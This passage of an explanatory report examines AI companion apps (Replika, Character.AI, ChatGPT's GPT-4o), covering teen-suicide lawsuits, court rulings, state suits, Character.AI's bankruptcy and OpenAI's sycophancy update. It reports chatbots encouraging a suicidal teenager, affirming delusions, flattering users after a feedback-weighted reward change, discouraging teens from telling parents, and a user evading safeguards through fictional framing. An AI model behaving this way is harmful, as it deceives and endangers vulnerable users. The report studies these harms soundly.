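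Luka has challenged the decision in court, and the Garante's website still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026. The authority lost a comparable case in March 2026, when a Rome court annulled its €15 million fine against OpenAI. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* attributes that result almost entirely to a procedural point that matters for cross-border enforcement. The judgment doesn't decide Luka's appeal, but Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, so it may also question whether Italy was the right country to act.

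### Whether a company owes its users continuity

When Luka restored the old companions, its chief executive said the only way to make up for users' loss was to return their partners "exactly the way they were". Luka had advertised a companion that was "always here", offered lifetime subscriptions and let people pay to call the companion a spouse. The argument for a duty of continuity is that a company that encourages such reliance bears some responsibility for what happens when it withdraws the product.

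Existing law gives this argument limited support. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* notes that the law barely addresses a companion that is openly artificial and performs as promoted. A companion that loses a paid feature may no longer perform as promoted, which would support a claim for a refund but probably not a claim to have the companion restored. Many users wanted their money back, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321 after the change.

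A duty to keep every feature would also protect features that hurt people. In February 2023, Replika could send sexual messages to children, and Luka had no reliable way to tell who was a child. Giving users two weeks' notice before removing the feature would have left children exposed to it for two more weeks. A company should also be free to change a companion's behaviour if the companion's apparent needs keep someone in a harmful attachment, even if the user experiences the change as a loss. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists both the lack of a natural end to the relationship and the company's power to shut the product down as potential sources of harm.

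This reply justifies removing an unsafe feature quickly, but not the way Luka did it. Luka could have explained the change on the day, offered refunds, and tried to make companions decline sexual messages without seeming to reject the user. If it had checked ages from the start, it might have kept children out without taking anything away from adults. Its later compromise wasn't based on age either. It restored erotic role-play for earlier customers but not new ones, although the earlier customers had not needed to give an age when they signed up.

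A more limited duty seems reasonable. Companies would give notice when delay is safe, explain the change when it isn't, and let users keep the old version when the reason for the change is commercial or technical rather than safety. The experiment with the cold companion suggests that keeping the old version would reduce distress but not remove it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed how a companion relationship should end. Besides Replika's users, users of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and of characters on the Chinese apps Doubao and Qwen have lost companions. Even a strict duty couldn't make a bankrupt company keep a companion running.

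### Replika's present product and rules

Replika still offers romantic partners. *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026) describes how Marigold, a relationship researcher, subscribed to Replika Pro, chose the avatar of an attractive middle-aged man and chatted with "Nate" for several weeks. Users can write a backstory that serves as the companion's memories. Scientific American lists partner and spouse among the relationship types that require payment.

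Luka's privacy policy has stated since February 2024 that the service is only for adults. New users must enter a date of birth, and anyone who enters an age under 18 has to wait 24 hours before trying again. When the Garante tested these checks in 2025, it found that users could avoid the wait by opening a private browser window. They could also change the date of birth in their profile to a child's and keep access. During conversations, the app asked users to confirm their age only if they explicitly said they were under 18. Users can flag inappropriate replies, but the Garante could not determine what Luka does with the reports.

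In 2023, Luka told the Garante that it would allow sexual conversations only for people who were already users on 1 February of that year. It promised to remove them altogether in Italy and offer a free version and a paid romantic one there, with the customer's payment card as a further age check.

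## Character.AI and the deaths of teenage users

Replika gives each user one companion, while Character.AI offers a library of characters written by the company and its users. To add a character, a user enters a name, a description and a longer definition, then shares it or keeps it private. Users can also write a role for themselves, such as a prince or a detective, so that a character treats them that way. They can type anything in the chat, which has no set ending, and the model continues the scene for as long as the user keeps writing.

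The person who writes a character has only partial control over it. Megan Garcia, who brought the best-known lawsuit against Character.AI, alleged that custom characters depend mainly on the company's own model and training data. This affects who is responsible for a conversation, because the company's model generates the replies even when a stranger wrote the character's description.

The evidence on why teenagers liked the app is mostly circumstantial. It was free, and until August 2024 it was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. Its chatbots portrayed celebrities, fictional heroes and, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), children's cartoon characters. A 13-year-old could talk to a favourite character and decide what happened next.

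TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, of which 2.1 million, or about 10%, are registered to minors. The number of children using the service may differ, because a child who gave a false age would be counted as an adult and one person can open several accounts.

### The allegations about Sewell Setzer

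Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The fullest account from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida is its *Order* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. The following account is therefore Garcia's, and no trial ever tested it.

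Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked to a teacher character and one described as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Garcia says he was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without Daenerys, and that both of them became depressed when they were apart. He spent more time alone, quit a school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version.

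His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app and thought social media was to blame. On 23 February 2024, Sewell's parents took away his phone, planning to keep it until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and told Daenerys he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible and encouraged him when he suggested coming right away. He took his own life moments later.

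Garcia's central claims treated the app as a dangerous product. She alleged that its design was defective because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms and often insisted they were real. She also alleged that the company failed to warn parents of the risks and negligently released the app despite knowing about them. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also criticized the app's memory, which she described as capturing a psychiatric profile of children.

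### What the judge decided in 2025

Character.AI and the other defendants argued that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A claim could therefore rest on a missing age check but not on a disturbing storyline.

This distinction is harder to apply to an AI companion than to the apps in the earlier cases Conway discussed. In one, a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver, a claim that did not depend on any idea the app expressed. A chatbot's "uhm" and its claim to be human are also design choices, but they consist of words.

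Conway allowed the negligence claim to proceed. Anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to reduce it or protect others from it, and she found that the complaint described such a risk. She rejected the argument that the company also owed Sewell a duty because it controlled the app he was using, since Florida law normally requires custody of a person before it imposes a duty to prevent suicide. The failure-to-warn claim also survived. The defendants objected that Garcia had not shown she usually read warnings or restricted her son's technology, but Conway said it was enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers.

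Conway also allowed the claims of deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment to proceed. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress, partly because their conduct was directed at Sewell and Garcia had not been present.

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, but it had not explained which similarities mattered. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision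 to a language model.

Free-speech advocates objected. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway got the question wrong. They have a reasonable case, since people wrote the characters, the company chose to train a model to play them, and Sewell wrote half of the dialogue himself. But winning on this point might not have ended the lawsuit, because the complaints about age checks and missing warnings don't depend much on what any character told him.

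### Google's alleged role

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas whose research on companions appears above), had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. According to Garcia, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged the two to stay and keep working on the technology. They left that November to start the company. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023, and in August 2024 it rehired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model.

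Google said it was a separate company from Character.AI, according to Michigan Public's (2024) report on a similar suit from Texas. In Florida, Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

Conway let Garcia pursue Google on two grounds. The first was that Google had supplied a defective component. Google would not have been liable just because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's chips. The second was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Garcia pointed to warnings from Google's own staff that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. This tendency, called the ELIZA effect, had been known for more than fifty years, so Google would have had difficulty arguing that the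 risk was unforeseeable. But knowing that a type of software carries a risk is different from knowing that another company is selling a defective version of it, and a trial would have had to address whether Google knew the latter.

### The settlement

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google before trial. According to ABC17 News, the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and did not immediately make the terms public. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen it.

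Companies settle lawsuits for many reasons, including cost and publicity. No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it contributed to Sewell's death or whether Google shared responsibility, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning about speech. Her conclusion on speech was provisional, and other judges may find her order persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Juliana Peralta

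Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, more than three months before Sewell. Her family sued in September 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represented both families, announced the suit with two others and alleged that Google Play's age rating misled parents into thinking the app was safe.

According to the complaint described in The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025), Juliana told a character about her worries about her friendships, and its replies encouraged her to rely on it. She told it several times that she planned to kill herself, but it did not offer resources or help. Her parents made similar claims in CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025).

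Her case appears to have ended in a settlement, as Garcia's did. The defendants settled four cases besides Garcia's, and the number and locations match the three suits announced that September in Colorado and New York plus the earlier one from Texas.

Garcia's complaint is mainly about the effect of the chatbot's replies on Sewell. The most serious allegation in Juliana's case is that the chatbot let her state a plan for suicide repeatedly without directing her to help. Such an omission can be easier to judge as a design failure, because it is a serious fault in the service whether or not anyone can prove that help would have saved the child.

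### What the chat logs can and cannot show

Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, but they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The public has mostly seen extracts chosen by the families' lawyers, and the companies never had to respond at trial with extracts of their own.

Even the quoted extracts can be read in more than one way. In one exchange, Sewell wrote that he would keep living and try to get back to Daenerys. In its reply, the chatbot asked him to stay faithful and not to take a romantic interest in other women. A defence lawyer could present the character as a reason he gave for staying alive, Garcia's lawyers could present it as drawing him away from everyone else, and both may be true.

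The last messages are also ambiguous. "Come home" is an ordinary line in a love story, and software that looks only for words such as "suicide" would miss it. Whether the company should have caught it depends on what Sewell had written before, and Garcia alleged that characters had made remarks about suicide in earlier conversations.

Other things may have contributed to his death, which makes it hard to say how much difference the app made. He had two diagnoses by then, his schoolwork was suffering, and he had just lost his phone. But the app could have caused or worsened the diagnosed conditions and the trouble at school, and losing the phone also meant losing access to Daenerys. Juliana was also worried about her friendships, and that worry could have led her to the chatbot.

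The two teenagers' journals contained the same phrase about "shifting" to another reality, which suggests a common influence, though not necessarily Character.AI. The idea of shifting into a fictional world was already popular among teenagers on social media.

The complaint also alleged that Sewell was too young to understand that Daenerys was not real. If so, a clearer warning might have helped. But adults who build their own companions know the companions are not real and still become attached, so it is at least as likely that Sewell also knew and that knowing made little difference.

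A court can consider one death without knowing how often such deaths happen, but a regulator deciding how dangerous the app is needs that number, and it can't be worked out from individual cases. Suppose that 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, and that two million teenagers use an app. About 100 of them would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. If the app raised the risk by a tenth, the number would be 110, and if it lowered the risk by a tenth, 90. In all three situations there would be bereaved families with distressing chat logs, and no one could tell from those logs alone whether the app had raised the risk, lowered it or had no effect.

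It is just as hard to tell whether the students who credited Replika with preventing their suicides would have died without it. Surveys of users, including a year-long one of Character.AI users, can track changes in loneliness, but they would need an enormous number of participants to detect a change in deaths.

### The company's changes and the ban on under-18s

Character.AI tightened its rules in stages:

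- In October 2024, around the time of Garcia's suit, the company announced changes to its models for minors, a clearer reminder that characters are not real people, and a notice after an hour's use. It had already added a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide-prevention line.
- In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers.
- In March 2025 it offered parents a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the app and with which characters, but not what they had discussed.
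- On 29 October 2025 it announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the limit until the ban took full effect on 25 November.

The app's age ratings also rose. By September 2025, it was rated "Teen" on Google Play and 17+ in Apple's store, according to CBS News.

To enforce the ban, the company combined its own model for estimating users' ages with outside services such as Persona, which can check a selfie or an identity document. It replaced chat with Stories, interactive fiction in which teenagers choose characters and a premise, then pick between options as the plot develops. They could still make videos with characters. This keeps much of the fictional appeal but gives teenagers no way to confide in the software. It therefore can't respond badly to a teenager who is planning suicide, but it also can't direct them to help.

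Some teenagers on the app's Reddit forum were angry about the ban, while others hoped it would end what they called an addiction. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, welcomed the change but said the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. Her worry is reasonable, given the withdrawal that some users described when Character.AI merely went offline and the distress of Replika's users in 2023.

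As with Replika, the way the company made the change is more open to objection than the change itself. Character.AI gave four weeks' warning, but it could have offered teenagers and their parents more help in that time without moving the deadline. A determined teenager can easily switch to another companion app or to ChatGPT, so a fall in teenage use of Character.AI would not necessarily mean that teenagers were using companions less.

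There is little independent evidence on whether the ban works. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce harmful replies described in a state lawsuit and couldn't. This informal check of the chatbot's behaviour did not test whether a child could get past the age check. To test that properly, researchers would have to create accounts as teenagers of known ages, behave as those teenagers do, and record how many gain access to open-ended chat and for how long. They would also have to count the adults wrongly locked out.

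The Illinois Attorney General says the states are concerned that the restrictions are incomplete, that users could get around them, and that a new owner could reverse them because the company adopted them voluntarily.

### State lawsuits and the bankruptcy

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement filing in Florida. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and its founders as defendants, but not Google. It relies on consumer-protection and data-protection law, so the state can seek penalties for misleading or unfair conduct without proving that the app caused a particular death. According to LegalReader, the state is seeking $2,000 or more per violation. The company responded that it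 had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for under-18s in the United States.

A less redacted version of the complaint, made public in October 2026, contains conversations from 2025, some with children, in which characters allegedly encouraged self-harm. The ban didn't take full effect until late November 2025, so conversations from that year don't necessarily show that it failed.

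In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued over a character that allegedly posed as a doctor and asked a court to stop the conduct immediately. The case does not depend on the user's age, so banning children from chat would not resolve it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits but lets states continue to enforce their consumer laws, although a state must join the other creditors to collect a penalty. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, so a buyer might acquire the app without the liabilities from running it.

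The chat histories have caused the most opposition. TechSpot reports that 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale because the plan did not require a buyer to honour the existing privacy policy or let users delete their data first. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a legal right to the data used to build its models. Jones also cites a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised to keep anything the user shared between the two of them.

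The company announced the auction's result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The court must still approve both sales, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026. If the platform sale goes through, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner.

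The company says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts or their data. But it can only exclude the children it has identified, so if its age check misclassified a 14-year-old as an adult, the buyer would receive that child's chats.

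## ChatGPT as a companion: GPT-4o, the lawsuits and OpenAI's changes

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant, and most conversations with it concern writing or practical advice. But users can make it a companion without installing anything or picking a character. Someone who starts with homework can mention a bad week, get a kind answer, and come back the next evening to talk about that instead. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

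GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, suited companionship well. Its replies were warm and informal, and it could hold a spoken conversation almost without delay, with laughter and changes of tone. The voice may have mattered less than it seems. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that in joint research with MIT, OpenAI's first study of attachment to ChatGPT, voice made no difference, while the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. Their conversations were also more emotional and sometimes included pet names.

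### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explained that during training, its software scores the model's responses to prompts, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

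A simplified version with two signals shows how this can produce flattery that nobody intended:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on users' feedback. Suppose a user announces a plan to quit a job tonight. A reply that questions the plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on feedback, while a reply that cheers the user on scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$, the questioning reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. With $w = 0.4$, the cheering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, but in general a modest change in weighting can reverse which reply the training favours.

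The actual update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Chai deliberately trained its companion app on engagement. OpenAI ended up with a similar problem while trying to learn which answers people found good.

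Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Their approval was a poor way to detect it, because people generally like being agreed with. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

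OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people were exposed even in a few days. The company has since begun testing for sycophancy before launch and committed to holding back a model if its personality is a problem, even when users like the model.

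### Losing GPT-4o, twice

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after giving two weeks' notice, and users protested again.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users couldn't choose it, so the figure understates its popularity among people who had the option. If the share applied to 800 million weekly users, it would be about 800,000 people.

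Some of what these users missed was probably behaviour that OpenAI was trying to reduce. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports less sycophancy, less unhealthy emotional reliance and over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. A model that flatters less may well seem cold to someone used to flattery, but a user could reasonably want to keep the warmth without the sycophancy.

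Bringing GPT-4o back also had a drawback. The subscribers who returned to it were probably among those most attached to it, and it was the model with the worse record of handling crises. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) notes that OpenAI still offered older, less safe models that October. OpenAI partly addressed this by rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

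OpenAI handled its second withdrawal of GPT-4o better than Luka handled the removal of erotic role-play from Replika, because OpenAI gave users time to prepare, which it had not done the first time. De Freitas found weaker signs of loss among ChatGPT users than among Replika users, possibly because most people use ChatGPT for things other than companionship.

### How many users show signs of distress

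OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The numbers of people below are based on ChatGPT's weekly users that month, about 800 million.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
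| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows together would count some people twice, because one user can show several signs.

These figures do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. About a tenth of the world's population was using it each week, and many of those people would have been suicidal or psychotic even if they had never used it. As with Replika, measuring its effect would require comparing users with similar people who don't use it.

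The estimates are also uncertain counts of people in distress. OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a great deal when a condition is rare. For example, if 50 of every 100,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, the system might correctly flag 45 of them. If it also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users, that would add about 50 people, and more than half of those flagged would be false alarms. The estimates also miss people who have suicidal plans but never mention them to ChatGPT.

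Emotional attachment is even harder to judge from a conversation. OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, but a chat may not reveal whether the user has stopped seeing friends. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is far below the 8% of UK adults who told Kirk and colleagues that they used AI weekly for companionship or emotional support. The figures can both be right, since most use of this kind needn't be worrying.

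The estimates are more useful for judging how much a small failure rate matters. If ChatGPT responded well to 99% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, 12,000 would still get a poor response.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son Adam had taken his own life that April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and, his parents say, was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say ChatGPT "had transitioned into the role of confidant and therapist".

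The Raines allege that ChatGPT repeatedly advised Adam to seek help but also gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him draft a note. They say OpenAI's monitoring system flagged his messages many times and the company did nothing, although it could have ended the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer. They also accuse OpenAI of loosening its safeguards before it released GPT-4o, so that the model continued conversations it would previously have ended.

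Adam died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before the sycophantic update, so rolling back that update did not remove any fault the Raines may prove in GPT-4o.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 response, it said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, and that he got around safeguards by pretending to be writing about a character. According to OpenAI, he also said that people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help. The company argued that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

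That last figure is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT only encouraged him, but it also suggests that the software detected the danger over 100 times and the conversations continued. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which listed safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needed to strengthen. The post was about ChatGPT in general and did not concede anything about Adam's case.

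The suit relies on negligence and strict product liability. To prove negligence, the Raines would have to show that OpenAI was careless. Under strict liability, they could win without proving carelessness if ChatGPT was defective. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that their argument depends on how safe an ordinary customer would expect the product to be. The federal judge in Garcia's case against Character.AI let similar claims proceed.

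On 3 February 2026, a judge coordinated the Raine case with eleven others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a trial judge took over. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that about two dozen suits were pending by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation was still going on when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* appeared on 1 December 2026, and it could last for years.

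The coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o, according to a *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs. The lawyers' filing blames a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, replies that prolong the conversation, and constant availability. These are largely the features that turn a language model into an AI companion, but some are also useful in an ordinary assistant. Remembering a project and answering at midnight don't by themselves make a chatbot defective, so the plaintiffs will need to show what made the combination of features dangerous.

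The cases also differ from those against Character.AI in the ages of the people who died. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the first eight cases, at ages 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, so even perfect age checks would have made no difference to them.

One of these was Zane Shamblin, aged 23. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* quotes messages in which ChatGPT replied with a farewell and praise when he indicated he was about to end his life. The reply was terrible, but as in Sewell Setzer's case, the messages don't show what he would have done after a better one.

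### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. Campbell (2026), in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, reported a suit by Oregon in November.

The states behind the eight October suits used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight attorneys general evidently found the case worth bringing, but their shared allegations did not come from eight separate investigations.

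Their main claim is that OpenAI misled the public, especially parents, about how safe ChatGPT was. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Like Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, these suits rely mainly on consumer protection law.

Companionship is only one part of these suits. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it imitate compassion to win users' trust, keep them talking and make them dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. The same complaints cover bad medical and tax advice, help with violence, and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. The states want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on OpenAI developing AI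 that can improve itself unless it meets safety conditions.

Some of the claims depend on ChatGPT's warmth and its memory of past conversations, but others would make sense without either. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT gave their daughter a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, which would be dangerous from any source. So would ChatGPT's alleged encouragement of a mass shooting at Florida State University. In that case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

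Other cases are only partly about companionship. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice, often combined with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The medical advice was the immediate danger, but the spiritual tone may have made him trust it more. The companionship claims are clearest in cases like Raine, where the plaintiffs say a bond with the chatbot replaced other sources of help.

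### How agreement can reinforce a delusion

Several plaintiffs say that ChatGPT strengthened false beliefs. Allan Brooks, whose case is among the twelve the court coordinated, says he spent three weeks in 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a major discovery in mathematics. He says he repeatedly asked it whether the idea was real, and it assured him that it was.

Repeated reassurance is persuasive because people normally treat agreement as evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance that their theory is right at 10%, then asks five well-informed friends, each working independently and twice as likely to agree with a correct theory as with a wrong one. If all five agree, the chance should rise to about 78%:

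$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^5 \approx 3.6 \quad\text{(odds in favour)}$$

A sycophantic chatbot agrees about equally often whether the theory is right or wrong, so its agreement isn't evidence about the theory. Five endorsements should therefore leave the chance that it is right at 10%. A user who gives them as much weight as the friends' answers will become nearly convinced without any new evidence.

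The conversation itself adds to the problem, because after many messages that treat the theory as true, the model is more likely to write another that does the same. The user then replies with more confidence, and that reply becomes part of the next prompt. Memory can carry the belief into a new session, which might otherwise have broken the pattern. Long conversations late at night can also deprive the user of sleep, which is a risk factor for mania and psychosis.

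The plaintiffs go further in their filing, asserting that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users. They cite "aberrant salience", the tendency in psychosis to find special meaning in ordinary events, which a chatbot could reinforce by treating each new coincidence as significant.

The clinical evidence is weaker than that assertion. In 2025, psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the idea. She had also been sleeping badly and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which could have contributed. Danish psychiatrists later searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Clinicians had no reason to ask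 every patient about chatbots, so the search could have missed many cases. In the cases they did find, the illness may have driven the chatbot use.

There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes affirm delusions, and this probably makes some people worse. Much less is known about whether, or how often, a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. A person entering a manic episode may sleep less, talk more and develop grand ideas, which would lead to long conversations with ChatGPT even if it had no effect on the illness. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions, which is more plausible than ChatGPT having created them.

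Delusions can also endanger other people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports a woman's allegation that ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions and helped him plan violence. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked temporarily and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge let a separate suit proceed alongside a similar state case. The plaintiff in that suit claims that OpenAI's design led a mentally ill man into delusion and violence. The ruling addressed whether two courts could hear overlapping cases, not whether ChatGPT was to blame.

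### What OpenAI changed, and the measured effect

OpenAI's most thoroughly measured change is an update to GPT-5 in October 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing model answers, reviewing responses and advising on what a good one looks like. OpenAI then trained the model to recognise distress, avoid affirming delusions and encourage contact with other people. It reported these results:

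| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired responses in everyday use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

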